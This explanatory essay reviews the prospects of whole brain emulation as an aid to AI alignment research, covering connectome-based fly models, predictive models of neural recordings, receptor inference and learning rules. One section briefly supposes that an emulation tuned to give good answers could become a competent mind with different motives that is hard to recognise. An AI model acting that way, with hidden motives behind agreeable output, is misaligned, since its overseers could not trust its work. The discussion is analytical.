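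The hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues called the result scientifically meaningless. All the learning took place in the artificial network, and they argued that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain. A peer review published by eLife treated *The digital sphinx* mainly as a reply to Eon's claims. The experiment doesn't show that Eon's fly is equally meaningless, since earlier experiments on live flies support Shiu's model, and a fly's connectome, unlike a worm's, evolved to control legs. But the video adds hardly anything to that support.

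### Large models of cortex

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with related goals and roughly €1 billion over a decade. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says several of its original goals proved harder than expected. Its partial models of the rat brain reached 4.2 million neurons, which he puts at about 2% of the total. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons of a mouse's visual cortex and adjusted the model until its firing resembled that of living mice. Researchers have since run a simplified model of roughly human scale on about 14,000 graphics processors, but it ran far more slowly than a real brain.

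The human-scale model is several hundred thousand times the size of Shiu's, but it contains less information about any real brain. Like the rodent models, it connects its neurons mostly by statistical rules, so researchers can't test its predictions by switching off the matching cell in a real animal, as they can with a fly's feeding neurons.

Making either simulation bigger wouldn't add anyone's memories. The mouse model can still help explain how typical cortex behaves, and the human-scale run tested whether computers can run a simulation that large.

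### What would count as a pass

Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. They want future models to be tested with deliberate disturbances as well as the usual tests of activity and behaviour. The tests below would be the most informative for a copy of a particular animal.

One test of a simulation is whether it predicts held-back recordings of the animal's brain better than a model built from another animal's map. A model that can't do this has captured only what members of the species have in common. It shouldn't be expected to score perfectly, because an animal's own neurons respond somewhat differently each time it sees the same thing.

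Neither fly model could be tested this way. Shiu's model used the wiring of one fly, while the experiments were done on others, and Lappalainen's tiled columns don't represent any single fly. A version of the test should be possible with the zebrafish larva that researchers recorded before imaging its brain, once its wiring map is complete.

Learned habits are a harder test. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a memory test for insects. In a blind version, researchers would train some flies to approach a smell and others to avoid it, then give their preserved brains to a team that doesn't know which is which. A faithful emulation should reveal how each fly was trained. Shiu's model gives every synapse the same strength, so it would miss any memory stored by strengthening existing synapses. It would probably fail the test unless training had changed the number of synapses.

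The last test is whether an emulation goes wrong in the same way as the animal when both lose the same neurons. Simulations are well suited to this test, and the project overview *OpenWorm* lists easy removal of parts among their possible uses. The test is also a good way to catch imitations, because a program that has only learned to reproduce normal walking is unlikely to reproduce the injured animal's limp.

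Existing fly models have come closest to passing this test, at least for flies in general. Earlier experiments had found five cell types necessary for feeding on sugar. When each was silenced in Shiu's model, the predicted firing of MN9 fell by more than 20% for three of them and by less for a fourth.

Only the test of learned habits would be practical for an emulated alignment researcher, so evidence on unseen activity and damage would have to come from animals emulated by the same method.

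## Predictive models trained on brain recordings

The fly simulations began with a wiring map, and researchers compared the simulated activity with a living animal's. Researchers can also model a brain without a map by recording thousands of neurons in a living animal and training a neural network to predict the recordings. Such a network makes predictions but takes no actions, so it is close to the non-agentic predictor in the uploading proposal. Its successes and failures give some idea of which missing steps a predictor could supply.

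### How the training works

The network's inputs are things that might affect the neurons, typically the video an animal is watching, its running speed and its pupil size. The network is trained to predict the neural activity that researchers recorded at the same moments. Most of these recordings come from calcium imaging, in which genetically modified neurons glow as calcium flows into them during firing. The glow changes more slowly than the spikes that cause it, so it is an indirect and rather blurred measure of them.

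Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its total loss, which is calculated by a formula that gives each wrong prediction a penalty. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used a Poisson loss for its model of the mouse visual cortex. If the network predicts an activity of *λ* and the neuron produces *k*, the penalty is *λ* − *k* ln *λ*, apart from a term that doesn't depend on *λ*. The penalty is smallest when *λ* equals *k*, and an error of a given size adds a larger penalty when the neuron is usually quiet. Penalising the squared error instead gave clearly worse predictions, with a 9.6% difference in performance.

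The researchers then test the network on videos it was not trained on. They measure the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, where 1 is a perfect match. Neurons' responses vary between viewings of the same video, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The highest score it could get is called the noise ceiling. Wang and colleagues divided their raw correlations by an estimate of this ceiling, so a raw correlation of 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.5 would count as 0.8.

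### Mouse visual cortex

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice while the mice watched videos with their heads fixed, standing or running on a treadmill. Their model has four parts. The first uses the mouse's eye position to work out how the screen looks to the mouse, and the second tracks its running and pupil size. The third, a large network called the core, processes the video together with this information. The fourth, the readout, converts the core's output into a prediction of each neuron's activity.

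They trained the core on more than 15 hours of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, then froze it and fitted the other three parts to four new mice. With this core, less than 30 minutes of recording gave a median score above 0.65 in every mouse, whereas models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The core also helped with artificial patterns, although they had trained it only on natural videos. For drifting stripes, 16 minutes of natural video gave a score above 0.55, and models trained from scratch again needed over an hour.

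Much of what visual neurons do therefore seems to be common to all mice, so a predictor can learn it once and reuse it. If the same is true of people, an emulation project would not have to model every neuron of every researcher from scratch.

The model also works for the MICrONS mouse, whose brain was later sliced and mapped. Its median scores across that mouse's recordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 without the shared core. Researchers can keep running visual experiments on the model although the tissue no longer exists. The model is a simulation rather than an emulation because it reproduces the neurons' responses without using the connections between them.

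Wang and colleagues found some relation between how a neuron responds and what it looks like. The model describes each neuron's responses with 512 numbers, and a simple classifier used these to pick the neuron's anatomical type out of 11 with 32% accuracy, against 9% by chance. Part of this could have come from imaging quality, which varies with depth, as the cell types do. But the numbers still improved the classification when the researchers took depth into account. The result is encouraging, but the classifier infers anatomy from responses, whereas emulation has to infer behaviour from anatomy, and 32% accuracy would be far too low for copying anyone.

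Several of the same researchers have since built a larger model, *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), using 323 recording sessions from 73 mice, with 2.3 million neurons in total. They report more than 150 billion separate measurements, which works out at roughly one to three hours of recording per neuron, or perhaps 400 to 1,000 hours altogether. OmniMouse accepts any mixture of video, behaviour and neural activity as input. When given the video and the previous second of activity, its forecasts of the next second had a correlation of 0.34 with the recordings. This figure isn't corrected for the noise ceiling, so it doesn't mean OmniMouse is worse than the earlier model. On a public test from 2023, it scored 0.33, compared with 0.29 for the winner of the original competition.

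Willeke and colleagues also found that making the network bigger helped only up to about 80 million parameters, and a version with 300 million was hardly any better. More recordings continued to help, but slowly. For one of the smaller versions, increasing the data from 8 sessions to 323 raised the same forecasting score from 0.25 to 0.32. The researchers suggest that richer data might lead to sudden new abilities, as it seems to have done in language models, but this is only an analogy so far. Their measurements suggest that an emulation project couldn't make up for missing recordings by buying more computers.

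Both mouse models have a more basic limitation for emulating the dead. They learn a separate set of parameters for each neuron from recordings of that neuron, so they can't predict the activity of a neuron that nobody has recorded.

### Forecasting a whole fish brain

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer et al., 2025) is a public test of how well models forecast neural activity in the zebrafish larva whose wiring Google, Harvard and Janelia are mapping. It provides two hours of activity from 71,721 of the larva's neurons, measured about every 0.9 seconds while the fish experienced nine kinds of visual scene. One of the nine is kept out of training entirely. A model receives either the last 4 seconds or the last 4 minutes of activity and predicts the next 30 seconds for every neuron. Its score is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded activity, so lower is better.

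Most models did better than repeating each neuron's recent average. A lookup table of each neuron's usual response to the current scene was harder to beat. When models had only 4 seconds of activity to work from, fewer than half of the training runs (53 of 120) beat the table at the end of the 30-second forecast. Letting models combine information from different neurons' activity traces gave no clear benefit, even though neurons constantly influence each other. A forecast can evidently be quite good without capturing how one neuron affects another, which is the most important thing for an emulation to get right.

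The errors also tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably helps the fish learn and remember. If the same pattern holds in human brains, a predictor would be least accurate where an uploaded researcher's knowledge is stored.

AI systems have already started to design the forecasting models. *Aster* (2026) describes one that spent about two and a half days writing and testing programs for this benchmark. It matched the best human-designed model's error of 0.0182 for one-step-ahead predictions, using 190 times less computing. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports another attempt at the same benchmark. These systems are closer to agents than to pure predictors because they choose what to try next, but people can confine them to writing and running code.

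Lueckmann and colleagues don't know the noise ceiling, so it is unclear how close 0.0182 is to perfect. Some of the error comes from true randomness in the brain, and some from influences that nobody recorded, such as neuromodulators, smells and sounds. The finished wiring map should help with smells and sounds, because researchers could then identify the sensory cells and give their activity to the model.

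### How coarse human data is

Models of the human brain use data from far more individuals but are far less detailed. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin et al., 2026) used 1,118 hours of functional MRI from 720 people, who were mostly watching films or listening to speech. Its model, TRIBE v2, passes the video, sound and words through existing AI models and predicts the response across the brain. It reproduces some classic findings, such as which areas respond most to faces or written words.

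TRIBE v2 was trained on 25 people and tested on 695 others. On the dataset with the clearest signal, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the correlation between a typical participant's own scan and that average. But an emulation has to capture how one person differs from the average. After further training on at most an hour of one person's scans, TRIBE v2 predicted that person's responses two to four times better than a simple model trained on that person alone.

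*RABBiT* (Moussa, 2026) models brain responses to speech, explicitly dividing them into a component that everyone shares and one specific to each person. The model made accurate predictions for 324 people in datasets it had not trained on. The individual component describes responses at the resolution of functional MRI, so it might show that someone's language areas respond unusually strongly to a voice, but would not contain what that person remembers about the speaker.

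TRIBE v2 also treats the brain as a passive observer, which d'Ascoli and colleagues call a more fundamental limit than the coarseness of the scans. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, instead predicts what a participant in a psychology experiment will choose next. It is a language model with extra training on more than 10 million choices made by some 60,000 people in such experiments, or fewer than 200 choices per person on average. A model can learn a lot from this data about human decisions in general, but almost nothing about how any particular brain produced them.

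### Which missing steps are prediction problems

A predictor can supply a missing step if the answer depends on something visible in the scan and someone has enough examples with known answers to train it. The table shows whether each of six missing steps meets these conditions.

| Missing step | Is it a prediction problem? | Training data needed | Does the data exist? | How to check an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
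| Segmentation | Yes | Images in which experts have traced the neurons | Yes for several animals, and for a little human tissue | Compare with neurons that people traced separately |
| Receptor densities from cell shape | Yes, if shape determines them closely enough | Samples from every region that show both the shape of each synapse and its receptors | Only for a few proteins at a time, in small samples | Label the receptors in tissue from a new brain |
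| Neuron parameters | Partly | Neurons that researchers recorded and stimulated, then scanned | Some for mice and one zebrafish, mostly without stimulation or receptor labels | Predict how living neurons respond when researchers switch others on or off |
| Unscanned tissue | Only for features that are typical of the region | Complete scans of similar tissue | Yes for small blocks, no for a whole mammalian brain | Hide part of a complete scan and compare |
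| Learning rules | Yes in principle | Long recordings of synapses changing as an animal learns | Hardly any | Predict how a living animal's synapses and behaviour change over days |
| The identity of one person | No | That person's own brain | Only if someone preserves and scans it | Test for memories and habits that the model's builders didn't know about |

Segmentation is the only step for which most of the data needed to train a predictor already exists. For receptors, neuron parameters and learning rules, a predictor might work very well after experimenters collect the data, but it can't replace the experiments. In 2021, Holler and colleagues inferred one measure of the electrical strength of cortical synapses from their structure, but a working neuron model requires many more measures.

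In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Lisa Thiergart suggested scanning only some of the brain, using AI to generate the rest, and testing whether the result is statistically indistinguishable from recorded activity. This could work where the brain repeats the same circuit many times, as the fly's visual system does. It would be much riskier in regions that store memories, because the generated tissue could pass a statistical test and still contain none of the person's memories. The same applies to generating replacements for tissue damaged before or during scanning.

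More data about other people doesn't help a predictive model capture a particular person's identity. If a scan of that person's brain exists, the model can help interpret it. Without a scan, it can produce only a typical person or an imitation based on the person's papers and conversations.

Anders Sandberg suggests checking several steps at once with what he calls a "neural pretty printer". Researchers would convert an artificial network that performs a known computation into realistic neurons, fold these into a piece of imaginary tissue and generate fake scans of it. They would then test whether their software could recover the original computation. Because the designers would know the right answer in full, they could find errors that a test on real tissue might miss. But the fake tissue would contain only the biology they knew about, so it couldn't reveal a variable they had left out.

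### A Rosetta stone for receptors

Inferring receptors from shape would save the most imaging. Davidad's preferred method, expansion microscopy, can label receptors but is slow. X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, can scan tissue much faster but can tell apart very few chemical labels. If shape turned out to predict receptor densities, a project would need expansion microscopy only for some samples from every brain area. It would use these to learn what davidad calls a "Rosetta stone" for translating shape into receptors, then scan the whole brain with X-rays. In more detail, it might work like this:

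1. Technicians take samples from every region of several preserved brains, expand them, and label dozens of kinds of receptor. There aren't enough distinct colours to do this in one go, so they either wash out each set of labels before adding the next or build labels that combine several colours like a barcode.
2. A neural network learns from each labelled synapse. Its inputs are the synapse's size and shape, the types of the two cells and their location in the brain, and its target is the measured density of each kind of receptor.
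3. Researchers test the network on labelled samples from a brain that played no part in its training.
4. If it passes, they apply it to the researcher's brain, which they have scanned only for shape. For every synapse, it gives a range of likely densities for each kind of receptor.

The predictions wouldn't all have to be accurate, because random errors mostly cancel. Suppose each synapse's estimated strength is wrong by 50%, with random, independent errors. For a neuron receiving equal input through 7,000 synapses, the error in the total would be only about 0.6% (50% divided by the square root of 7,000). If a memory depends on just 100 of those synapses, the error in their combined input would be 5%. Errors in the same direction wouldn't cancel. If the network overestimated one receptor by 10% everywhere, every neuron with that receptor would be wrong in the same way. The third step therefore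 has to measure consistent bias as well as the average error.

The Rosetta stone would fail if synapses that match in shape, cell type and location often had very different receptors. In the test, the network's error would then stay large however many labelled samples it trained on, because more samples can't supply information that those features don't contain. The Rosetta stone would also fail if the network worked for brains in its training set but not for a new person's brain.

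The network could also fail less obviously, by learning only the average receptor densities for each type of cell. It might still score fairly well, since cell types differ a lot. Researchers should therefore compare it with a table of those averages, much as ZAPBench compares forecasts with each neuron's usual response. If the network did no better than the table, the emulation would have the person's wiring but only average receptor densities. If davidad is right about how brains store memories, such an emulation would lack many of the person's memories.

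Researchers have to measure receptors before they can find out whether the shortcut works. Davidad accepts this in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, and puts labelling on the critical path even if shape later makes most labelling unnecessary. He was about 70% confident that membrane proteins, which include receptors, would be a blocker.

### Induction and deduction

The host of the davidad dialogue wondered whether a project could avoid scanning by training a giant network to predict neural activity, as language models predict words. Davidad thought this would be slightly better than imitating words, because neural activity reveals more about the process that generates a person's behaviour. But he expected the network could still go wrong in situations unlike its training data.

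His reason is that such a network generalises by induction. Many mechanisms fit the same recordings, and which one the network learns depends partly on its built-in tendencies. That mechanism might behave differently from the brain in situations nobody recorded. In davidad's view, a physical scan captures the causes of the activity, so a model built from it could calculate by deduction what the brain would do in a new situation, and the tendencies of any learned components would not affect the result.

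The evidence is mixed on how far these models generalize beyond their training data. The core trained on natural videos did well on noise patterns and drifting stripes, but these were still patterns on a screen in front of a mouse with its head fixed. In *ZAPBench*, a model that relied on information about the scene did badly on the scene left out of its training. Some of the connectome-constrained fly models performed their task almost as well as the others while getting a neuron's preferred direction backwards. An uploaded researcher would be in a stranger situation than any of these, running as software for subjective years and thinking about unsolved problems.

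Davidad's contrast is too sharp, though. A scan shows where the receptors are, but not how a neuron with those receptors behaves, which has to be learned from experiments on other neurons. His own plan includes a machine-learning team to learn the equations for neural activity from labelled scans. If those equations are wrong, the emulation will be wrong even if it deduces their consequences correctly.

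Even so, learning rules for the brain's parts is safer than learning the behaviour of the whole. When a person thinks of a completely new proof, most of the neurons involved are probably receiving familiar kinds of signals. A rule that predicts neurons well under ordinary conditions might therefore still work when the person's thoughts are new. It could fail if the emulated neurons faced unfamiliar conditions, such as years without normal hormones or sleep.

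Sandberg also warned in the dialogue that biological systems have so many adjustable parameters that researchers might keep changing them until a bad model fits the data very well. Because of the good fit, they would not see that something was missing or have any clue where to look for it.

### Does filling gaps make the copy less human?

One opponent of emulation research argued in 2026 that every gap filled by machine learning makes the result less human. If builders can't measure some mechanism, they might train a replacement until the whole model performs well, but a component that works is much easier to find than the one humans have. The model might behave like the original person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverge from them as its artificial learning rule changes its synapses. Training it to imitate the person wouldn't necessarily fix this. Language models, for example, imitate people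 fairly well without working the way people do.

If this is right, gap-filling undermines the main reason for preferring uploads to other AI, because each trained replacement removes some of the causes the copy shares with the original. A partly artificial mind might be more capable than a faithful one, which would make it harder to notice that anything was wrong.

The best reply is that a gap-filling model doesn't have to be an unconstrained imitation. The Rosetta stone would learn from measured receptors, and nobody would reward it for making an upload clever or agreeable. The wiring and the shape of each synapse would also restrict what it could do. Its mistakes would not have been selected for usefulness, so they would be more likely to cause confusion or seizures than to produce a competent mind with different motives. A confused upload would be terrible for the person, but easier to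 recognise than one with different motives.

Researchers can also test gap-fillers on living tissue. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes one method, the inception loop. The researchers recorded mouse neurons responding to 5,100 natural images, trained a network to predict the responses, and used the network to design new images. They then recorded the same neurons' responses to these images. This is a harder test than predicting responses to more natural images, because the researchers can choose images for which the network makes an unusual prediction. Similar tests on human organoids could show whether a model of human neurons stays accurate outside its training data.

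This reply is strong for receptors, which researchers can measure directly in samples. It is much weaker for learning rules, because hardly any measurements exist to train or test them on. Builders who wanted the upload to learn would be tempted to train a rule on the results they wanted, which is what the objection warns about. Requiring biological evidence would avoid this, but it would bring back the slow experiments that machine learning was supposed to replace.

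Developers would also be under pressure to train the finished emulation, because the first complete one would probably malfunction and need adjusting. The BAAIWorm team tuned the connections in their worm model until its activity looked right, but a human project would have no whole-brain recordings to match. Adjusting billions of synapses until the emulation gives good answers about alignment would leave much more room to introduce new abilities than changing a single value that applies to every synapse, as Shiu's team did for the fly.

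Sandberg expected researchers to be able to tell the two kinds of result apart by checking whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as they would in a living brain. He also guessed that the simplest way for a system to appear to have many human traits is to actually have them. This guess is plausible for a model that has to match the activity of thousands of neurons while researchers deliberately interfere with them. It is less convincing for conversation, because language models already imitate many human traits without having human neurons.

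## Experiments on learning and slow change in neurons

Learning rules are the part of the brain that predictors have the least data on, and an alignment researcher can't work without them. Research takes days or months of trying ideas, finding out why they fail and remembering the reasons. A frozen emulation, which reproduces fast electrical activity but not plasticity, couldn't retain those reasons. The host of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* had heard davidad compare such an upload to the patient H.M., who couldn't form new memories of facts or events after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953. H.M. could still hold a conversation, and with practice he got better at drawing while watching his hand in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. A frozen emulation would be more impaired than H.M. because none of its synapses would change, so it couldn't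 learn the drawing skill either.

### How much a frozen emulation could do

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that an emulation of the brain's electrical structure alone might be useful and fairly easy to make. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, is much less hopeful. In the comments on the davidad dialogue, he agreed that people can do a lot without changing their synapses. For example, someone who has never thought about an upside-down purple tree can imagine one and immediately answer questions about it. But Byrnes thought that GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023, did this about as well as people, and it already existed. Unlike GPT-4, people could figure things out over minutes, hours or weeks, which he thought mainly involved permanent changes to synapses.

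Another commenter guessed that if a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad were uploaded without plasticity just before the exam, the upload would do about as well as the original. Byrnes had no firm view, but suspected that most of the figuring out had happened during the months of practice. He wrote that a frozen upload of the physicist Edward Witten would be far better at string theory than GPT-4, but couldn't write groundbreaking new papers because it couldn't build new knowledge on top of new knowledge.

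Byrnes's comparison is now somewhat out of date. A language model's weights, which roughly correspond to synaptic strengths, usually stay fixed while it works on a problem, yet by 2025 some models were solving olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Fixed connections therefore allow more new reasoning than he seemed to expect. But a language model can use many pages of its own reasoning at once, whereas people can hold only a few items in mind, and a frozen emulation would have the same limit as people. It could write notes, but it would have to reread them each time as if somebody else had written them. Such an emulation might be good at checking a short argument in the researcher's own field, but it would probably be bad at developing a new one.

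### The argument from fast thought

Davidad begins with what he calls the standard argument for ignoring most of the material in a brain, such as the chemical marks on its DNA:

1. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even more quickly.
2. In that time, chemicals can't diffuse much further than across the gap at a synapse.
3. Everything else in a fast response must therefore be electrical.
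4. Electrical signals depend on differences in voltage, which in brain tissue exist only across membranes.
5. All the information processing in fast thought therefore depends on membranes and synapses.

Davidad calls it highly unwarranted to conclude, as many people do, that a map of neurons' shapes and connections is enough, because he expects dozens of kinds of membrane protein to matter. He would measure the density of each kind across the whole surface of every neuron, including the parts away from synapses.

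Davidad gave glia about a 30% chance of being a blocker, compared with 70% for membrane proteins. Another participant had objected that the argument from speed doesn't rule out glia, since they affect both synapses and the speed of signals along axons. Davidad accepted that producing a working human mind might require learning something about glia. He added that whatever glia compute probably depends on their own membrane proteins, and that a brain scan would include them anyway.

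The argument is good as far as it goes, but it covers only short periods. Let *x* stand for the fast-changing voltages and currents, *θ* for slow properties such as synaptic strengths and receptor densities, *u* for inputs from outside and *m* for chemical conditions such as hormone levels. Then a brain model needs two rules:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *θ*, *u*)

d*θ*/d*t* = *g*(*x*, *θ*, *m*)

Davidad's argument is about *f*. For a few seconds *θ* hardly changes, so a model can keep it at the scanned values, which means setting *g* to zero. That doesn't work for an afternoon of thinking. One commenter complained that most of what people care about takes more than five minutes, not three seconds. Running the upload faster doesn't avoid the problem, because at 10,000 times normal speed it would still live through a day, in under nine seconds of real time.

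The learning rule *g* may also depend on many more molecules. *Calcium signaling and postsynaptic density dynamics* cites estimates of more than 1,000 to 1,500 different proteins in the postsynaptic density, a packed layer just behind the receiving membrane of an excitatory synapse. They include enzymes and structural proteins as well as receptors, and synaptic activity continually rearranges them. A model might not need to track each one, since many could matter only through their combined effect. But davidad's estimate of "dozens" is for fast signals, and nobody has a comparable figure for learning.

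### Byrnes's eight examples

Byrnes doubts that measuring individual neurons will be enough. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, a 2023 reply to the davidad dialogue, he argues that researchers will also have to work out what the brain's circuits are for and how they work. He and davidad agree that the first job is to map a human brain's wiring, but disagree about whether measuring each neuron can then replace understanding how the brain works as a whole.

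For example, animals learn to avoid a food if they become nauseous a few hours after eating it, but not if the nausea comes within minutes or after several days. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum found two molecular changes in the insular cortex that seem to explain this. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One wears off after about three hours, the other after about eight. Someone who assumed that these neurons respond only to the last few seconds of input could collect a great deal of data and still be unable to make sense of it.

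Another example is the release of milk during suckling. Every few minutes, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, although neither synapses nor electrical junctions connect them. Researchers took decades to build a model that reproduced the pulses from the properties of the individual cells. In that 2008 model, the cells release oxytocin and other signalling molecules from their dendrites, which normally receive signals. The researchers had easy access to the cells and knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to explain, but people emulating a whole brain would have neither advantage for most of its circuits.

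Three of Byrnes's examples concern chemistry inside cells. Neurons can store some information through changes in gene activity, and gene activity in some glia follows a daily rhythm that influences behaviour. Metabotropic receptors set off chains of reactions inside a neuron instead of letting ions through, and can change its plasticity rules. Another example is an odd synapse in the thalamus that joins three neurons. The other two are the attempts to model the worm *C. elegans* and a lobster circuit of a few dozen neurons, which biologists still can't fully explain after decades of work.

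An uploaded researcher could manage without some of these functions. Byrnes accepts that taste aversion is one of them, but he suspects it belongs to a broader category. He thinks people find it easier to use an idea they thought about three hours ago than one they last thought about yesterday, and that this may matter for research. He recalled a paper proposing a molecular explanation but couldn't find it, so this part of his case is conjecture. In the comments on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he also conceded that the worm's failures are less decisive than they seem, because davidad had worked on the problem and remained hopeful.

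The disagreement depends partly on how many kinds of component the brain has. If it has thousands of circuits made from a few kinds of neuron, characterising the neurons should be easier than understanding the circuits. Byrnes suspects that the brain has about as many kinds of component as circuits. He thinks there are at most hundreds or low thousands of circuits, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify them along with the rest of the body. Even if he is right, a very large project might be able to handle a few thousand kinds of component. His more serious objection is that people who don't know what a circuit does can't tell whether they have measured the right things, so they would have a bad model and no idea how to fix it until the simulation suddenly behaved correctly.

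A commenter on the same post suggested a way to avoid modelling the mechanisms. Researchers would fill a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors, then train a neural network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. This could capture the effects of learning without anyone writing down a rule, but only the effects that appeared in the recordings. To try this with people, researchers would have to record how experts develop new ideas over months, and the result would still only imitate the behaviour without reproducing its causes.

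### Reading a synapse's strength from its size

Synaptic strength is the slow property that a scan seems most likely to reveal. Holler, Köstinger and colleagues tested this in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021). According to the University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength*, the researchers placed glass electrodes in two neighbouring neurons in a slice of mouse cortex, made one fire and measured the response in the other. They then filled both cells with dye, traced their branches under a light microscope, and used an electron microscope to find and measure the synapses between them. Larger synapses produced proportionally stronger responses.

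This is encouraging, but it comes from very few cells. Schuhknecht's doctoral thesis on the same project, *Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (2019), reports recordings from 59 connected pairs of neurons, but only 10 pairs, with 16 synapses in total, were good enough for comparing structure with function. The correlation between total synapse area and average response was 0.73. With ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so synapse size might predict connection strength very well or rather poorly. The ten pairs also had stronger connections than the other pairs in the thesis, and all their neurons were excitatory cells in one layer of one cortical area.

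An emulation also needs more than each connection's average strength. A synapse releases neurotransmitter in packets, and Holler and colleagues estimated that each synapse has at least 2.7 release sites on average. Suppose a connection has *N* sites, each site releases a packet with probability *P*, and each packet adds *Q* millivolts to the response. If the sites act independently, the average response is *NPQ* and its variance is *NP*(1 − *P*)*Q*².

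When *Q* is 0.28 millivolts, the average in the thesis, a connection with 7 sites and a release probability of 0.6 gives an average response of about 1.2 millivolts, and so does one with 14 sites and a probability of 0.3. But the standard deviation is 0.36 millivolts for the first and 0.48 for the second. The two connections would probably also respond differently to a rapid series of spikes, since a higher release probability tends to use up the available packets sooner. An emulation based only on their average strength would treat them as identical.

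Molecular measurements might distinguish them. *Variability in the Munc13-1 content of excitatory release sites* recorded connected neurons in the hippocampus, then measured the amounts of several proteins at the same synapses. It found between 1 and 17 release sites in each active zone, the patch of membrane where packets are released. A predictor would need paired data like this for many other kinds of connection. Extra measurements of shape may add less, because *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* reports that the visible features of a synapse, such as its area and number of packets, mostly increase together. This helps when one feature is hard to see, but it also means the features carry much of the same information.

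### Changes over seconds, hours and days

Short-term plasticity lasts from a fraction of a second to several seconds. Researchers measure it by making a neuron fire twice in quick succession and comparing the second response with the first. In one set of experiments on the part of rodent cortex that processes whisker signals, the two responses were similar on average, but strong connections always weakened. Synapse size could therefore give a predictor some information about short-term plasticity. The predictor would probably need other information too, because connections onto the same neuron varied as much as connections across the whole layer.

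The results also depend on the conditions in the dish. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* notes that calcium concentration and temperature affect neurotransmitter release. Human spinal fluid can contain as little as 1.2 millimoles of calcium per litre. If an experiment used more calcium, a model based on it could overestimate release at every synapse, and these errors wouldn't cancel out.

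Long-term plasticity lasts for hours or longer. In 1973 Bliss and Lømo reported that brief bursts of electrical stimulation strengthened synapses in the rabbit hippocampus for hours. Later experiments showed that the order of spikes can matter. In a common model, if the receiving neuron fires a time *t* after the sending neuron, the synapse strengthens by

Δ*w* = *A* e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *τ* is around 20 milliseconds, and it weakens by a similar formula if the order is reversed. Models of this kind reproduce what happens under particular laboratory protocols, but nobody knows how well they work for natural activity. This one would give essentially zero for a gap of three hours, so it couldn't explain the taste aversion. It also has no input for sleep or hormones.

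Synapses also change without learning. *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes significant spontaneous changes in synapse size, which cast doubt on the idea that individual synapses are stable records of memories. If memories survive such changes, they might also survive modest errors in the synapse sizes measured in a scan. But an emulation meant to run for years would have to reproduce whatever keeps the memories intact.

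### Drugs, sleep and genes

A memo posted on LessWrong in 2026, about whether emulation will matter for the transition to advanced AI, argues that learning rules are more delicate than fast signals. Its author wrote the main text while working with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, and says that the appendices are less polished and mostly the model's work. According to the memo, people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, whereas small chemical differences can change how people learn, feel and behave:

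- Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories. An emulation with a similar error might talk sensibly but fail to retain its results.
- SSRI antidepressants alter emotional processing and behaviour. A comparable error could change which problems an upload cared about or how readily it gave up.
- Sleep loss impairs the consolidation of memories, partly through its effects on protein production. An upload may therefore need a working equivalent of sleep.
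- A change of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects cognitive style. Average values for the species might therefore miss something about the individual.

The memo concludes that slightly wrong learning rules would probably produce a coherent mind that slowly diverged from the original, much as a person might after taking a drug for a long time. That seems plausible, but the evidence doesn't separate learning from fast signals as neatly as the memo suggests. Benzodiazepines strengthen the response of a fast inhibitory receptor, so their effect on memory also shows how much the fast signals matter. People with brain injuries aren't a good test of small errors throughout the brain, because their remaining neurons still work properly.

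The genetic evidence can also support a more hopeful conclusion, because people with either version of COMT can be good researchers. An emulation whose errors were no larger than the normal differences between healthy people might still do useful work, although it wouldn't be an exact copy.

### The cost of measuring learning

High-resolution imaging kills the tissue, so researchers cannot scan a synapse, let the animal learn something, and scan the synapse again. They can scan one group of animals before training and another group afterwards, but this does not show how individual synapses changed. If half of them strengthened by 20% and half weakened by 20%, the average would stay the same. Microscopes that work on living brains can image the same place repeatedly, but they are too coarse to show a synapse's structure in the necessary detail. Electrodes can follow a connection in a slice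 of brain tissue for hours, but only under artificial conditions.

The 2026 memo instead suggests measuring a very large number of neurons once each. Technicians would grow human neurons from stem cells for one to three months, give each a known stimulus under known chemical conditions, then fix it after a set time and measure its molecules. The estimates below come from one of the appendices that the AI model mostly wrote.

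| Neuron measurements | Microscopes | Approximate cost of a one-year campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | $0.5–1 trillion |

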